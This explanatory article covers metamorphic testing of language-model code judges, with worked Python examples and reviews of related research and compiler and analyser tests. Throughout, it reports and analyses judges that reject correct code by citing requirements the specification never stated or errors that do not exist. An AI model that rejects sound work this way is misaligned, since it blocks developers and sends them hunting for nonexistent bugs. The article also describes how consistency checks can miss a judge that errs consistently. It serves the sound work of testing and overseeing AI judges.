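# Metamorphic testing of LLM code judges: what stable and unstable verdicts reveal about the rejection of correct code

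## Code judges and the problem of checking them

A code judge is a language model that reads a specification and a program and reports whether the program meets the specification. Language models are AI systems that produce text in reply to text, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The specification states what the program must do, usually in ordinary language, such as "return the sum of the even numbers in a list". The judge gives a verdict of accept or reject based on the text alone, without running the program, much as a person might review a colleague's code by reading it.

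Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, print the complete instructions for one such judge. An opening message tells the model that it is a senior software engineer who specialises in code review. The model is then given the requirement, the code of one Python function, and three steps. It must first answer YES or NO, ignoring indentation errors and missing type hints. If the answer is NO, it must explain why, citing particular lines, conditions or behaviours, and then supply a fixed version. Jin and Chen also ran two shorter versions of the instructions, one asking for only the verdict and the other for the verdict and a brief explanation.

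Code review is the obvious place for such a judge. Before a change goes into a shared codebase, somebody normally reads it to check that it does what it should, which is slow. Where good tests exist, a team can run them. But many review settings, as Jin and Chen point out, have neither thorough tests nor a formal specification, only a description of the task and the code itself. A teacher grading exercises that have no tests is in the same position. A team could also use a judge to rank several candidate patches for one bug. In an automated pipeline, the verdict may block a change or trigger the next step without a person checking it, so a wrong verdict does harm immediately.

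### Two kinds of wrong verdict

Suppose a judge receives 200 programs, 100 of them correct and 100 faulty, with these (invented) results:

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Program is correct** | 70 (right) | 30 (false rejections) |
| **Program is faulty** | 5 (false acceptances) | 95 (right) |

A judge makes a false rejection when it rejects a correct program and a false acceptance when it accepts a faulty one. This judge rejects 30 of the 100 correct programs and accepts 5 of the 100 faulty ones, so its false rejection rate is 30% and its false acceptance rate is 5%. Overall it is right 165 times out of 200, or 82.5%. A judge with 5 false rejections and 30 false acceptances would also score 82.5%, although anyone using both would notice the difference.

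The share of a judge's rejections that are wrong also depends on how many of the programs are correct. If nine in ten of a team's submissions are correct, the judge in the table would reject 270 correct programs and 95 faulty ones out of 1,000 submissions. About three quarters of its rejections would lead a developer to look for a bug that does not exist.

The literature has no standard names for these errors. Jin and Chen treat "correct" as the positive answer, so a false rejection is their false negative. Testers tend to think of the fault as the thing to find. Cem Kaner's *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing*, for example, calls the rejection of correct behaviour a "false alarm" and the acceptance of wrong behaviour a "miss".

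Overcorrection is a judge's systematic tendency to find faults in correct programs, and it is measured by the false rejection rate. Jin and Chen found rates from 22.5% to 91.9% across five models from 2024 and 2025, depending on the model, the benchmark and the prompt. The models justified some rejections by citing requirements that the specification never stated or runtime errors for which the code offered no evidence. However, some specifications are loose enough that a rejection is debatable.

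Showing a judge only correct programs is enough to measure overcorrection. *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (2025) describes such a set-up, in which the model must explain its answer and propose a revision only after it has wrongly answered "No". But a judge that accepted everything would get a perfect score. Jin and Chen's 2026 study pairs each correct program with a buggy version, over 1,400 programs in all, which also reveals false acceptances.

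### The oracle problem

Counting false rejections requires knowing which programs are correct, and this is often unknown. Software testers faced the same problem decades before there were language models to test.

A test oracle is any means of deciding whether the output of a system under test is correct. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) traces the term to William Howden's work in 1978. Howden had a broad view of what could serve as an oracle, and his examples in a 1981 passage reprinted by the testing site DevelopSense include tables, hand-calculated values, simulated results and informal descriptions of requirements.

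The oracle problem is the difficulty of finding an oracle, which is a way to tell whether a program's output is correct. Elaine Weyuker described it in a 1982 paper, "On Testing Non-Testable Programs". People write some programs precisely because they don't know the answer. Weyuker also noticed that a tester can often be sure a result is wrong without knowing the right one. In an example from DevelopSense, a program that gives 4.2 as the cosine of an angle must be wrong, whatever the angle, because no cosine is greater than 1.

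Barr and colleagues, who collected 694 publications on oracles and related topics from 1978 to 2012, use two terms that fit code judges well. An oracle is sound if everything it accepts is correct, and complete if it accepts everything that is correct. A judge that accepts incorrect code is therefore unsound, and one that rejects correct code is incomplete. They write that, in general, no oracle can be both sound and complete.

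Their survey also covers written documentation as a source of oracles. Ordinary language is ambiguous, so testers who wanted to check a program against a plain-English description mostly had to read it themselves. The automatic methods of the time either converted the text into a formal specification or required the writer to use a restricted form of English. A code judge differs from these methods because it works directly from ordinary English.

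The oracle problem therefore arises twice. A team uses the judge as an oracle because it has no tests that would settle whether a program is right, but checking the judge's verdict also requires knowing whether the program is right. Benchmarks get around this with an answer key for their own tasks. For each task, somebody has written a reference solution, which is a program the benchmark supplies as correct, and usually some tests. A company's private code has no such key, and having experts write one would take most of the labour that the judge was supposed to save.

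Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) review 93 studies in *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* and list open-ended output among the things that make language models hard to test, because a question may have many acceptable answers. A code judge is easier to test in that respect because it has only two possible verdicts. If the specification is clear, one of them is right, but it is hard to find out which.

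### Metamorphic testing

Metamorphic testing can partly check a system without an answer key by comparing the system's outputs with one another. Testers call a test successful when it reveals no error, and they usually set it aside. Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) considered this wasteful and proposed in *Metamorphic Testing* to build new tests from successful ones, on the assumption that the program still contains a fault. They called the approach metamorphic because new test cases evolve from old ones. They drew on Weyuker's paper and on Manuel Blum's program checkers, small programs that verify another program's output.

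One of their examples is a faulty program for solving systems of linear equations. Given three equations in three unknowns, it returns the correct solution, so substituting the solution back into the equations would not reveal the fault. A second run with the second and third equations swapped reveals it, because the program reports that no solution exists even though the swap cannot change the solution. Another example concerns the shortest path between two points in a network whose links run both ways. Confirming that a path is the shortest is hard in a large network, but it is easy to request the path in the opposite direction and check whether the distance is the same.

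The standard illustration is the sine function, for which sin(π − x) = sin x at every angle x, or, in degrees, sin(180 − x) = sin x. Chen, Kuo and colleagues (2004), in *Metamorphic Testing and Beyond*, describe a tester who runs a sine program on 57.3 degrees and gets 0.8415. With no table of sines to hand, the tester cannot tell whether that is right. The tester then runs the program on 180 − 57.3, which is 122.7 degrees, and gets 0.8402. The two outputs ought to be equal, so the program has a fault. (As it happens 0.8415 is the correct value, but the comparison alone does not reveal which output is the bad one.)

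In this example, 57.3 is the source input and 122.7, which the tester derives from it, is the follow-up input. The rule that the two outputs must be equal is a metamorphic relation, a property that must hold between the outputs for two or more related inputs if the system is correct. Metamorphic relations need not be equalities. Satisfying one is necessary for correctness but not sufficient. For example, a program that returned zero for every angle would pass this test but still be wrong.

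The 2004 paper also reports tests of a faulty sine program. The researchers first ran it on five angles with well-known sines, such as 0 and 90 degrees, and all five answers were correct. They then used ten relations to derive follow-up inputs from the same angles. Every angle exposed the fault through at least two relations, and 90 degrees did so through seven. Benchmarks may miss faults in the same way, because their scores also rest on cases where people already have the answer.

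Two of the ten relations never caught the fault, though, and one caught it every time. In a further experiment with 21 faulty versions of a shortest-path program, swapping the start and the end exposed more failures than renumbering the points of the network did. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to the order of the search, which swapping the ends reverses and renumbering leaves much the same. They advise choosing relations that make the second run as different as possible from the first. It is less clear whether this advice applies to language models, because renaming variables makes little difference to a conventional program but may matter to a model that works from text.

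In the 2018 review *Metamorphic Testing*, Chen, Kuo and colleagues presented the method as a way both to generate test cases and to verify results. The second use makes the method attractive for checking code judges.

### A program and its rewrite

To apply the method to a code judge, a tester needs two inputs that should receive the same verdict. Testers usually create them with a semantics-preserving rewrite, which changes a program's text but not its behaviour. *Metamorphic Testing of Deep Code Models* (Asgari, de Koning and colleagues, 2025) reviews 45 studies that test models of code this way, with rewrites such as renaming variables, adding code that has no effect, or using a different kind of loop.

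Take the specification "Given a list of integers, return the sum of the even numbers in it", and this Python function:

```python
def sum_even(numbers):
    total = 0
    for n in numbers:
        if n % 2 == 0:
            total += n
    return total
```

The function goes through the list and adds each number that leaves no remainder when divided by 2. Here is a rewrite with a different loop:

```python
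def sum_even(numbers):
    total = 0
    i = 0
    while i < len(numbers):
        if numbers[i] % 2 == 0:
            total += numbers[i]
        i += 1
    return total
```

This version keeps count of its position in the list and stops when it reaches the end. The two functions return the same number for every list of integers. They differ on some inputs that the specification does not allow. For example, a Python generator produces values one at a time and has no length, so the second function crashes on it while the first works. "The same behaviour" therefore means the same behaviour on the inputs that the specification covers.

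The system under test is the judge, and the Python function is only part of its input. The source input is the specification with the first version of the function. The follow-up input is the exact same specification with the second version. The tester gives each input to the judge in a separate conversation, so that the first verdict cannot influence the second, and compares the verdicts. The relation is that the verdicts must be the same, because if one version meets the specification, so does the other.

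A judge might break this relation because the `while` loop has an index and a stopping condition, `i < len(numbers)`, that the original lacks. The false rejections that Jin and Chen catalogue include claims of an off-by-one error in code whose boundaries are correct, and a judge prone to that mistake could make it about the new stopping condition. If the judge accepted the `for` loop and rejected the `while` loop, a tester would know that one of the verdicts was wrong without working out what the function should return for any list.

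The relation also applies to incorrect functions. Changing `== 0` to `== 1` in both versions makes them add up the odd numbers instead. The verdicts should still agree, but the judge should now reject both.

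## Theory: what a stable verdict can and cannot prove

### The invariance relation

Let J(s, p) stand for the verdict that a judge J gives on a program p under a specification s. Let T be a semantics-preserving rewrite, so that T(p) is the rewritten program. The comparison between the `for` loop and the `while` loop then fits on one line:

> J(s, p) = J(s, T(p))

The invariance relation requires a judge to give p and T(p) the same verdict, because the two programs are either both correct or both faulty. A judge that breaks this relation has misjudged one of them.

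Verdict stability, like any metamorphic relation, is necessary for correctness but not sufficient. A judge that rejected every correct program and accepted every faulty one would be stable on every pair while getting every verdict wrong.

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) generalizes this reasoning. If some inputs satisfy a relation P, the right answers to them must satisfy a relation Q, even if nobody knows what those answers are. A model whose answers break Q is wrong on at least one of the inputs. For a code judge, P means that two programs behave alike under the same specification, and Q means that their verdicts are equal. The paper mostly uses rules without exceptions, so that every violation is a real mistake, but it finds fewer mistakes as a result.

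In practice too, a more stable model can produce worse solutions. *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI* (de Zarzà, de Curtò and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 19 science problems, each in its original wording and in several rewordings. The researchers scored each solution by its similarity to a reference solution, and called a model stable on a rewording if its score moved by less than 0.05. Hermes-4-70B had an average score of 0.667 and was stable 50.7% of the time, while Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 0.514 and was stable 79.6% of the time. The larger Hermes and Qwen3 models fell between these two on both measures, and ranking the four by score gives the reverse of ranking them by stability. Textual similarity is a crude measure of whether a solution is right, and 19 problems are few, so these results don't establish that better models are generally less stable.

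### How much error a flip proves

Suppose a tester has N pairs, each made of a program and its rewrite, and the judge flips on F of them. A verdict has only two possible values, so in every flipped pair exactly one verdict is wrong. The judge gave 2N verdicts in all, and at least F of them are wrong:

> error rate ≥ F / 2N = half the flip rate

In the other pairs the two verdicts agree, and they are either both right or both wrong. Counting those gives an exact equation:

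> error rate = half the flip rate + share of pairs with two wrong verdicts

The tester can observe the first term without an answer key. The second term contains everything that the invariance relation misses.

Each flipped pair also contains one right verdict, which limits how high the error rate can be. With a flip rate of 10%, the judge is wrong at least 5% and at most 95% of the time. With a flip rate of zero, the error rate could be anything from 0% to 100%. The flip rate can reach 100% only if the judge is wrong exactly half the time, and above that error rate, the more often a judge is wrong, the lower its maximum flip rate. The highest false rejection rate that Jin and Chen measured was 91.9%. A judge that rejected correct programs and their rewrites at that rate could flip on at most 16.2% of the pairs. A judge with a low flip rate can therefore be very accurate or very inaccurate.

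Testing more rewrites of the same program can raise the guaranteed minimum error rate. If a judge accepts four of five equivalent versions and rejects the fifth, either the rejection is wrong or all four acceptances are, because the right verdict is the same for all five. At least 20% of the verdicts are therefore wrong. In general, the error rate for a program is at least the share of verdicts in the minority. The tester averages this share over all programs, and with two versions of each, the average is again half the flip rate. The majority verdict can still be wrong. For example, a judge biased against index variables might reject four versions of a correct program and accept only the one without an index.

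These bounds hold whatever causes the flip, including repeat noise, where a judge changes its verdict on an identical input. But they assume that the rewrite preserves the program's behaviour. *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance* (2023) contains a counterpart to the minority bound for groups of inputs whose true labels differ. A classifier that must give every input in such a group the same answer is wrong on at least the minority labels. Similarly, if a rewrite breaks the program, a judge that keeps its verdict is wrong about at least one version, and a flip that the tester counts as an error may be correct.

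In *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation*, Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2025) prove the same inequality for models that write code. A model writes two programs independently for one task, and both are run on the same input. If the outputs differ, at least one program is wrong, so the probability of a disagreement is at most twice the probability of an error. They tested this on 16 models and two benchmarks, with ten programs per task. Disagreement revealed 69% of the tasks with errors on one benchmark and 66% on the other, and it never flagged a task without errors. On the remaining third or so of the tasks with errors, the programs agreed but were wrong. Generating 50 programs instead of ten raised the detection rate by only eight percentage points.

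A code judge's errors could well go undetected more often than that, because two wrong verdicts on equivalent programs are always the same, whereas two wrong programs may differ from each other and so reveal the error.

### Two judges with the same false rejection rate

Suppose a tester has 100 correct programs and one rewrite of each. Judge A rejects the same 40 programs in both forms. Judge B rejects each version independently with probability 0.4, so its figures are expected values.

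| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts both versions | 60 programs | 36 programs |
| Accepts one and rejects the other | 0 programs | 48 programs |
| Rejects both versions | 40 programs | 16 programs |
| False rejections in 200 verdicts | 80 (40%) | 80 (40%) |
| Flip rate | 0% | 48% |
| Error rate that the flips prove | 0% | 24% |

Both judges are wrong 40% of the time. A tester without an answer key would learn that Judge B is wrong at least 24% of the time, but would learn nothing about Judge A's error rate. The other 16 percentage points of Judge B's error rate come from the 16 programs it happened to reject twice.

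Further rewrites narrow the gap for Judge B. The expected minority share is about 30% with five versions of each program and about 35% with ten, and it approaches 40% as the number grows. For Judge A, it stays at zero no matter how many versions the tester writes.

Real judges probably make both kinds of mistake. A judge that imagines an off-by-one error in a `while` loop is responding to the form of the code, and may drop the objection if the loop is written differently. But some of the false rejections that Jin and Chen catalogued cite requirements that the specification never stated. If a judge reads the same extra requirement into a task every time, rewriting the program will not change the verdict, and invariance tests will miss the overcorrection because they detect only inconsistent verdicts.

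A judge that rejects everything never changes its verdict, so it passes every invariance test even though its false rejection rate is 100%. A judge that accepts everything also passes these tests.

No analysis of agreement can remove this limit. Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges*, examines what can be concluded when two graders disagree and there is no answer key. In his example, GPT-4 and a group of people each graded 25 comparisons of chatbot answers, choosing the first answer, the second, or a tie. He checked every possible count of each grade in the unknown key. In no case could both graders have been right more than half the time on all three grades, so at least one of them failed to meet that standard, but the method cannot identify which. If they had agreed, he could have concluded nothing about their accuracy, because both could have been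 perfect or both mistaken. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (2025) compares this kind of test to a smoke alarm, which indicates that something is wrong but cannot identify the cause.

### Reading a flip

What a flip means depends on what the tester knows about the program.

| Verdicts on the two versions | Program is correct | Program is faulty | Nobody knows |
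|---|---|---|---|
| Accept both | No error | Two false acceptances | No visible error |
| Accept one, reject the other | One false rejection | One false acceptance | One error of unknown kind |
| Reject both | Two false rejections | No error | No visible error |

For a correct program, the order of the verdicts also matters. If the judge accepts the original and rejects the rewrite, a benchmark containing only the original would record a success, so the flip reveals a false rejection that the benchmark score misses. If the judge rejects the original and accepts the rewrite, the benchmark has already counted the error, and the flip shows that the objection depended on how the code was written.

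A tester can look for that second pattern deliberately. Zheng and colleagues define metamorphic testing in a way that allows the follow-up input to depend on the output for the source input. For example, if a judge rejects a `while` loop and cites its stopping condition, the tester can try a version without a stopping condition. Acceptance would suggest that the objection was to the form of the code.

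When nobody knows which programs are correct, a tester can count the flips but can't tell how many contain a false rejection and how many a false acceptance. Suppose a team has 1,000 submissions, of which 900 are correct, and the judge flips on 10% of the correct ones and 30% of the faulty ones. That makes 90 flips on correct programs and 30 on faulty ones, so three quarters of the flips contain a false rejection. With flip rates of 2% and 50%, there would be 18 and 50, and most flips would contain a false acceptance. To measure how much of the total is overcorrection, somebody has to determine which programs in a sample of the flips are correct, by testing them or reading them closely. The 120 flips in the first case are still a much shorter list than the 1,000 submissions, and each contains a mistake by the judge.

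With a label, the tester knows that p is correct and therefore that T(p) is correct, so one reference solution can yield ten or a hundred programs known to be correct, without further work by experts. The tester can then count how many of these programs the judge rejects, instead of relying on the lower bound. This count exposes Judge A as readily as Judge B. The rewrites also add variety to the benchmark, which usually has one reference solution per task, in one person's style. The published solution may have been in the model's training data, but the rewrites are less likely to have been.

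The extra programs are not independent tests, though. Judge A would repeat its verdict on all ten versions of a program, so 1,000 verdicts from 100 original programs would reveal no more about its error rate than one verdict per original. The extra programs also use the same tasks and specifications, so testing how a judge handles other kinds of task requires new tasks.

### Inserting a bug

A directional relation requires the verdict to change. Let M be an operation that inserts a small fault, so that M(p) is a mutant of p. If p is correct, the relation has two parts:

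> J(s, p) = accept and J(s, M(p)) = reject

In the `while` version of the function that adds up even numbers, for instance, the tester could change the stopping condition from `i < len(numbers)` to `i < len(numbers) - 1`, so that the function ignores the last number in the list. A judge should accept the original and reject this mutant. The mutant must give a wrong output on at least one input that the specification covers, since some small changes to a program don't change what it does.

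Here is how four simple judges fare on a correct program, its rewrite and its mutant:

| Judge | Same verdict on original and rewrite | Accepts original, rejects mutant |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | Passes | Fails |
| Rejects everything | Passes | Fails |
| Accepts only the exact text of the original | Fails | Passes |
| Is always right | Passes | Passes |

The judge that accepts everything fails on the mutant. The judge that rejects everything fails on the original, but it would get a perfect score from a tester who recorded only whether it caught the mutants. The third row shows why directional relations are not enough on their own. A judge might recognise a published solution and reject any change to it, harmless or not. It would accept the original and reject every mutant, so only a harmless rewrite would reveal the problem.

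When nobody knows whether p is correct, mutants reveal less about false rejections than about false acceptances. Suppose p and its mutant give different outputs on an input for which the specification allows only one output. At least one of the two programs is then faulty, so a judge that accepts both has made a false acceptance. But a judge that rejects both may be right, because both programs may be faulty. Likewise, a judge that rejects any number of programs may be right every time, unless the tester knows that at least one of them is correct. Comparing verdicts can therefore expose a judge that accepts everything, but can never by itself expose one that rejects everything. To catch consistent overcorrection, a tester needs some programs that are known to be correct.

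The remaining pattern, in which a judge rejects the original and accepts the mutant, is suspicious but not conclusive, because the change might have repaired an existing bug. Other fields have relations of this type without that ambiguity. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-turbo whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects, then asked again after making their criminal records better or worse. A worse record should never turn a refusal into bail, but it did for 78 suspects (5%).

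The *Judge Reliability Harness* of Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) combines the two kinds of relation for judges of ordinary text. The software rewrites an answer so that the verdict should flip, and also changes the layout, wording or length in ways that should leave the verdict alone. In a related experiment, the researchers edited records of AI agents at work so that 16 broke the grading rules and 16 complied. Claude Opus 4.5 judged 15 of the compliant records and 11 of the violations correctly, while Gemini 2.5 Pro judged 12 and 14 correctly. Both were right on 26 of the 32 records, but Gemini wrongly objected to four compliant records and Claude to only one. The sample is too small to rank the two models.

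### How far a few relations can replace an answer key

For conventional software, a few relations can come close to replacing a test oracle. For *How Effectively does Metamorphic Testing Alleviate the Oracle Problem?* (2014), Liu, Kuo and colleagues taught metamorphic testing to university students in a three-hour session. The students then had 90 minutes per program to write relations for five Java programs, including one that multiplies matrices and one that finds the nearest neighbours of a point. They produced 99 distinct valid relations, which exposed three real faults in two of the programs.

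Liu and his colleagues corrected those faults and generated 4,733 mutants of the five programs. They compared the relations with two other testing methods, each with a budget of about 1,000 test cases. One ran the mutants on random inputs and detected only crashes. The other compared every output with that of the correct program, which served as an oracle. On their scale, a set of relations scores 0 if it detects as many mutants as the crash-only method and 1 if it detects as many as the oracle.

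Together, all the relations for a program scored between 0.96 and 1.18. (A score above 1 is possible because the relations create test inputs of their own.) On average, three to six relations were enough to reach 0.9, depending on the program. Of the 99 relations, 19 reached 0.9 alone and 14 stayed below 0.1. Four experienced testers sorted the relations into groups of similar ones, and the researchers drew varied sets from different groups. In 14 of 20 comparisons, these varied sets detected significantly more mutants than random sets of the same size, and did so more reliably.

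Liu and colleagues use an analogy to explain why so few relations are enough. Suppose a program should compute one polynomial but computes a different one, and neither has a degree above ten. The two can agree on at most ten inputs. If there are thousands of possible inputs, a few random checks will almost certainly include one where they differ. Similarly, a faulty program is unlikely to satisfy several different relations by chance.

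The analogy is weaker for a code judge, because two wrong verdicts on equivalent programs always match, whereas a wrong number rarely satisfies an equation. The students' relations also tested different properties of each program, while renaming a variable, changing a loop and reordering two statements all test whether the judge's verdict stays the same. More rewrites of this sort would not expose Judge A. A varied set of tests for a code judge has to include mutants and programs that are certainly correct. Liu and colleagues also warn that mistakes in the specification make metamorphic testing less effective. They chose programs with clear specifications and checked them carefully, but a team with an ordinary backlog of loosely worded tasks cannot assume its specifications are as reliable.

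No set of relations is complete for all purposes. *Minimum Complete MR Subsets under Semantic-Mutation Fault Models* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) calls a set complete for a given list of faults if it exposes every fault on the list that the available relations can expose. Finding the smallest such set is as hard as the Set Cover problem, which has no known efficient exact solution, though a simple procedure gets reasonably close. The paper also shows that testing one typical fault from each class is safe if every relation that exposes the typical fault also exposes the rest of its class. For a code judge, the list would contain ways of rejecting correct code. A rewrite that makes the judge report a nonexistent boundary error in a `while` loop may not do the same for a recursive function, so it may be unsafe to treat all such false reports as one class.

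If metamorphic relations are poorly chosen, good and bad judges can have similar pass rates. *SANE* (Ludwick and Hsiao, 2026) tested 11 models as judges of whether a summary is faithful to its source, and compared each model's pass rate on metamorphic tests with its performance on a human-labelled benchmark. Judges of very different quality had similarly high pass rates on tests from the Judge Reliability Harness, which uses the same kinds of change for every judge. The rank correlation between these pass rates and benchmark performance was 0.100, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The paper's own system, also called SANE, first works out what a particular judge should be sensitive to and then designs tests for that. Its correlation was 0.852. The comparison covers only one task, which does not involve code, and uses 55 test cases from the older system and 165 from SANE.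 Still, it gives testers reason to check on at least a few labelled programs that a pass rate tracks accuracy before using it to choose a judge.

### Answers that people cannot check

Consistency checks are most useful where no answer key is possible. Fluri and colleagues began with chess because the best programs play so much better than people that nobody can say whether their evaluation of a position is right. But rotating or mirroring a position without pawns or castling cannot change who is winning. They generated 200,000 such positions and had Leela, a superhuman chess program, evaluate each in several orientations, on a scale from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). The evaluations differed by more than 0.05 for 20.2% of the positions and by more than 0.25 for 0.6%. In rare cases they differed drastically, so at least one of them had to be badly wrong.

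Giving Leela eight times as much computation reduced failures by a factor of three to six and a half. Searching for positions that cause failures, instead of drawing positions at random, uncovered up to nine times as many of the larger failures. A tester of code judges could likewise search for the rewrites most likely to flip a verdict. This would be a good way to find mistakes, but the resulting flip rate would no longer estimate how often the judge errs on ordinary code.

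In one of their legal experiments, a model predicted whether a case involved a human rights violation, and the researchers paraphrased the fact to which the model had given the most weight. This changed half of the "no violation" predictions but only 7% of the "violation" ones. A single flip rate for the whole set would have hidden this difference. For a code judge, the equivalent is to count changes from accept to reject separately from changes from reject to accept.

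Forecasts are another case, since nobody can check them until the event. A model's probabilities for an event and its opposite should add up to 100%, and paraphrasing the question should not change the forecast. GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, broke the first rule by more than 20 percentage points on 10.9% of questions, and its forecasts for paraphrases differed by more than 20 points on 12.5%. When the researchers told it to work out the opposite question and answer both together, violations of the first rule fell to 2.9%, but violations of the second rose to 17.3%. A developer who trains or prompts a judge until it satisfies one relation should therefore test it on others, and on labelled programs, before concluding that it has become more accurate.

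## Precedents: metamorphic tests of compilers and static analysers

Compilers and static analysers, like code judges, take programs as input, and testers have used rewritten programs to find faults in both. A compiler translates source code into instructions that a processor can run. Most compilers also optimise the program, reorganising it to run faster or take less space without changing what it does. A static analyser examines a program without running it and warns about likely faults. Of the two, the analyser is closer to a code judge, because a false alarm about sound code is much like a false rejection.

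### Equivalence modulo inputs

The most serious compiler faults are miscompilations, in which the compiler reports no problem but produces a program that does the wrong thing. To find them, Le, Afshari and Su (2014), in *Compiler Validation via Equivalence Modulo Inputs*, used a weaker relation than full equivalence. Two programs P and Q are equivalent modulo a set of inputs I if they give the same output on every input in that set:

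> P(i) = Q(i) for every i in I

On all other inputs they may differ. Such pairs are easy to make, because code that never runs on an input cannot affect the output for it. Orion, the tool that Le and his colleagues built for the C language, works in four steps:

1. It compiles P with optimisation switched off, runs it on the inputs in I, and records the outputs and which lines ran.
2. It makes a variant by deleting a random selection of the statements that never ran. Most programs get about eight variants.
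3. It compiles each variant at several levels of optimisation.
4. It runs the compiled variants on the same inputs and compares their outputs with the recorded ones. Any difference points to a compiler bug.

The method works because a compiler must produce correct code for every possible input. It therefore analyses even the statements that never run, and deleting them changes which optimisations it applies.

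Orion made one of its variants from a small program in the test suite of the C compiler GCC. The program passes values to a function that makes ten checks and aborts if any value is wrong. All the values are right, so the ten abort statements never run, and Orion deleted five of them. Clang, another C compiler, compiled the original correctly but miscompiled the variant. The deletions made the function short enough for Clang to copy it into the place that called it, where two optimisations together caused the error. The first loaded a three-byte record as a four-byte block. The second treated reading the fourth byte as illegal and left out instructions that should have filled in the record.

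In another case, GCC made an error that looks a lot like a false rejection. Orion had deleted statements from a loop that never ran. GCC then moved a subtraction from that loop into one that did run, where the result overflowed. The original program had no such overflow, but at one optimisation level GCC warned that the code had undefined behaviour, for which the C standard sets no rules. GCC also turned the program into an infinite loop, when it should have stopped at once.

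Over eleven months, Le and colleagues filed 195 reports about GCC and LLVM. Developers confirmed 147 distinct bugs and had fixed 110 of them by March 2014. The confirmed bugs included 95 miscompilations, 33 crashes and 19 cases of extreme slowness. None of the original programs had triggered a bug. Testers who rewrite programs that a code judge has accepted likewise hope to find errors that the originals did not reveal.

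However, 191 of the reports came from programs that the tool Csmith generated at random, and only one came from an existing open-source project, so it is unclear how many of these bugs matter in ordinary code. At least one did, because other people later ran into it when compiling the video player MPlayer.

Le and colleagues describe their work as a form of differential testing, which usually means comparing several compilers on one program. The compiler researcher John Regehr discusses it as metamorphic testing in his blog post *Finding Compiler Bugs by Removing Dead Code*. Sun, Le and Su later extended the idea in *Finding Compiler Bugs via Live Code Mutation* (2016) by altering code that does run, and Luo, Xia and colleagues applied it to software for quantum computers in *QEMI* (2026).

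The deletion step does not work for code judges, though. Given the list [1, 3, 5], the function that adds up the even numbers in a list never reaches the line `total += n`, so replacing that line with `pass`, which does nothing, leaves the output unchanged. But the function would then return 0 for every list, and a judge should reject it. A compiler tester can run the compiled program on the chosen inputs alone, but a judge's verdict covers every input the specification allows, so rewrites used to test a judge must preserve behaviour on all of them.

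### Warnings that appear or vanish

Static analysers need that stricter kind of rewrite too, since they also assess a program as a whole. In *Statfier*, Zhang, Pei and colleagues (2023) tested five Java analysers with 12 semantics-preserving rewrites, such as moving a value into a separate variable or replacing a `for` loop with a `while` loop. They took their starting programs from the analysers' own test suites and documentation. Statfier runs an analyser on a program, rewrites the program, runs the analyser again and compares the number and types of warnings. If these are the same, it rewrites the new version further.

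Zhang and his colleagues treat a warning that vanishes as a missed fault and a warning that appears as a false alarm. The invariance relation alone does not justify this, because a vanished warning could also mean that the original warning was false. The interpretation is still reasonable because developers had written most of the programs to trigger a particular rule, so the right report was usually known.

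In one case, the analyser PMD missed an encryption key written directly into the code, which is a security risk. PMD warned about the key in the original program, and again after Statfier moved it into a variable. The warning disappeared when Statfier split that line in two, declaring the variable first and then assigning the key to it, because PMD's rule checked only values assigned in a variable's declaration.

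An even smaller change caused a false alarm. Java gives a character field the value 0 by default, so PMD warns when a programmer sets one to 0 explicitly. It correctly gave no warning about `char c = 1`, but when Statfier changed the line to `char c = 0 + 1`, PMD checked only the first number and reported a redundant 0. Testers of code judges look for the same pattern, in which a tool accepts correct code but rejects an equivalent version.

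Statfier found 79 bugs. Developers confirmed 46, fixed 26, and added variants for 26 of the bugs to their official test suites. They rejected none of the reports, although they declined to fix three of the bugs. A filter removed another 14 findings that were spurious. In one, Statfier had wrapped a statement in an `if`, and the analyser SpotBugs correctly reported that the new code had duplicate branches. The rewrite had preserved the program's behaviour but broken one of the analyser's rules. Because some analysers also check coding style, Zhang and colleagues left out changes to names and comments. A code judge, however, should assess only whether the program meets the specification, so clumsy but correct code is a fair test for it.

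Statfier rewrites the lines that a warning cites and the lines that feed into them. When Zhang and colleagues chose places at random instead, they found no bugs within the same time limit. A tester could likewise start from the lines that a code judge cites in a rejection. But this helps less in the search for hidden false rejections, because that search starts from accepted programs, where the judge has given no objection to follow.

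### Why false alarms are the rarer find

Tests of analysers have mostly revealed missed faults. *An Empirical Study of False Negatives and Positives of Static Code Analyzers* (2024) used a metamorphic strategy that found 14 new issues, of which 12 were missed faults and two were false alarms. Developers confirmed 11 of the 14.

The choice of starting programs probably explains much of this imbalance. Of the programs Statfier used, 94% already contained at least one violation, so there were many warnings that could disappear and few clean programs on which a false warning could appear. A tester looking for false rejections by a code judge should start from correct programs.

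In *StaAgent*, Nnorom, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) looked only for missed faults. They had language models write a faulty program for each of an analyser's rules, write tests to confirm the fault, and then rewrite the program. This exposed 64 faulty rules in five analysers, though by publication developers had confirmed or fixed only five and most had not yet replied. In 43 cases the analyser caught the fault in the original but missed it in a rewrite. In the other 21 it missed the fault in both the original and at least one rewrite. An invariance test that compared those two reports would have missed these consistent errors. The researchers found them only because they knew that the original was faulty.

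LLM4SAST, the most recent of these tools, adds relations that can expose such errors. *Combining LLM and Dynamic Analysis for Universal Testing of Static Application Security* (Zhang, Pei and colleagues, 2026), from the team behind Statfier, uses GPT-4o to change programs in three ways. A semantics-preserving rewrite should leave the warnings unchanged. A repair should remove the warning about the repaired fault. Inserting a new fault should leave the existing warnings in place and may add to them.

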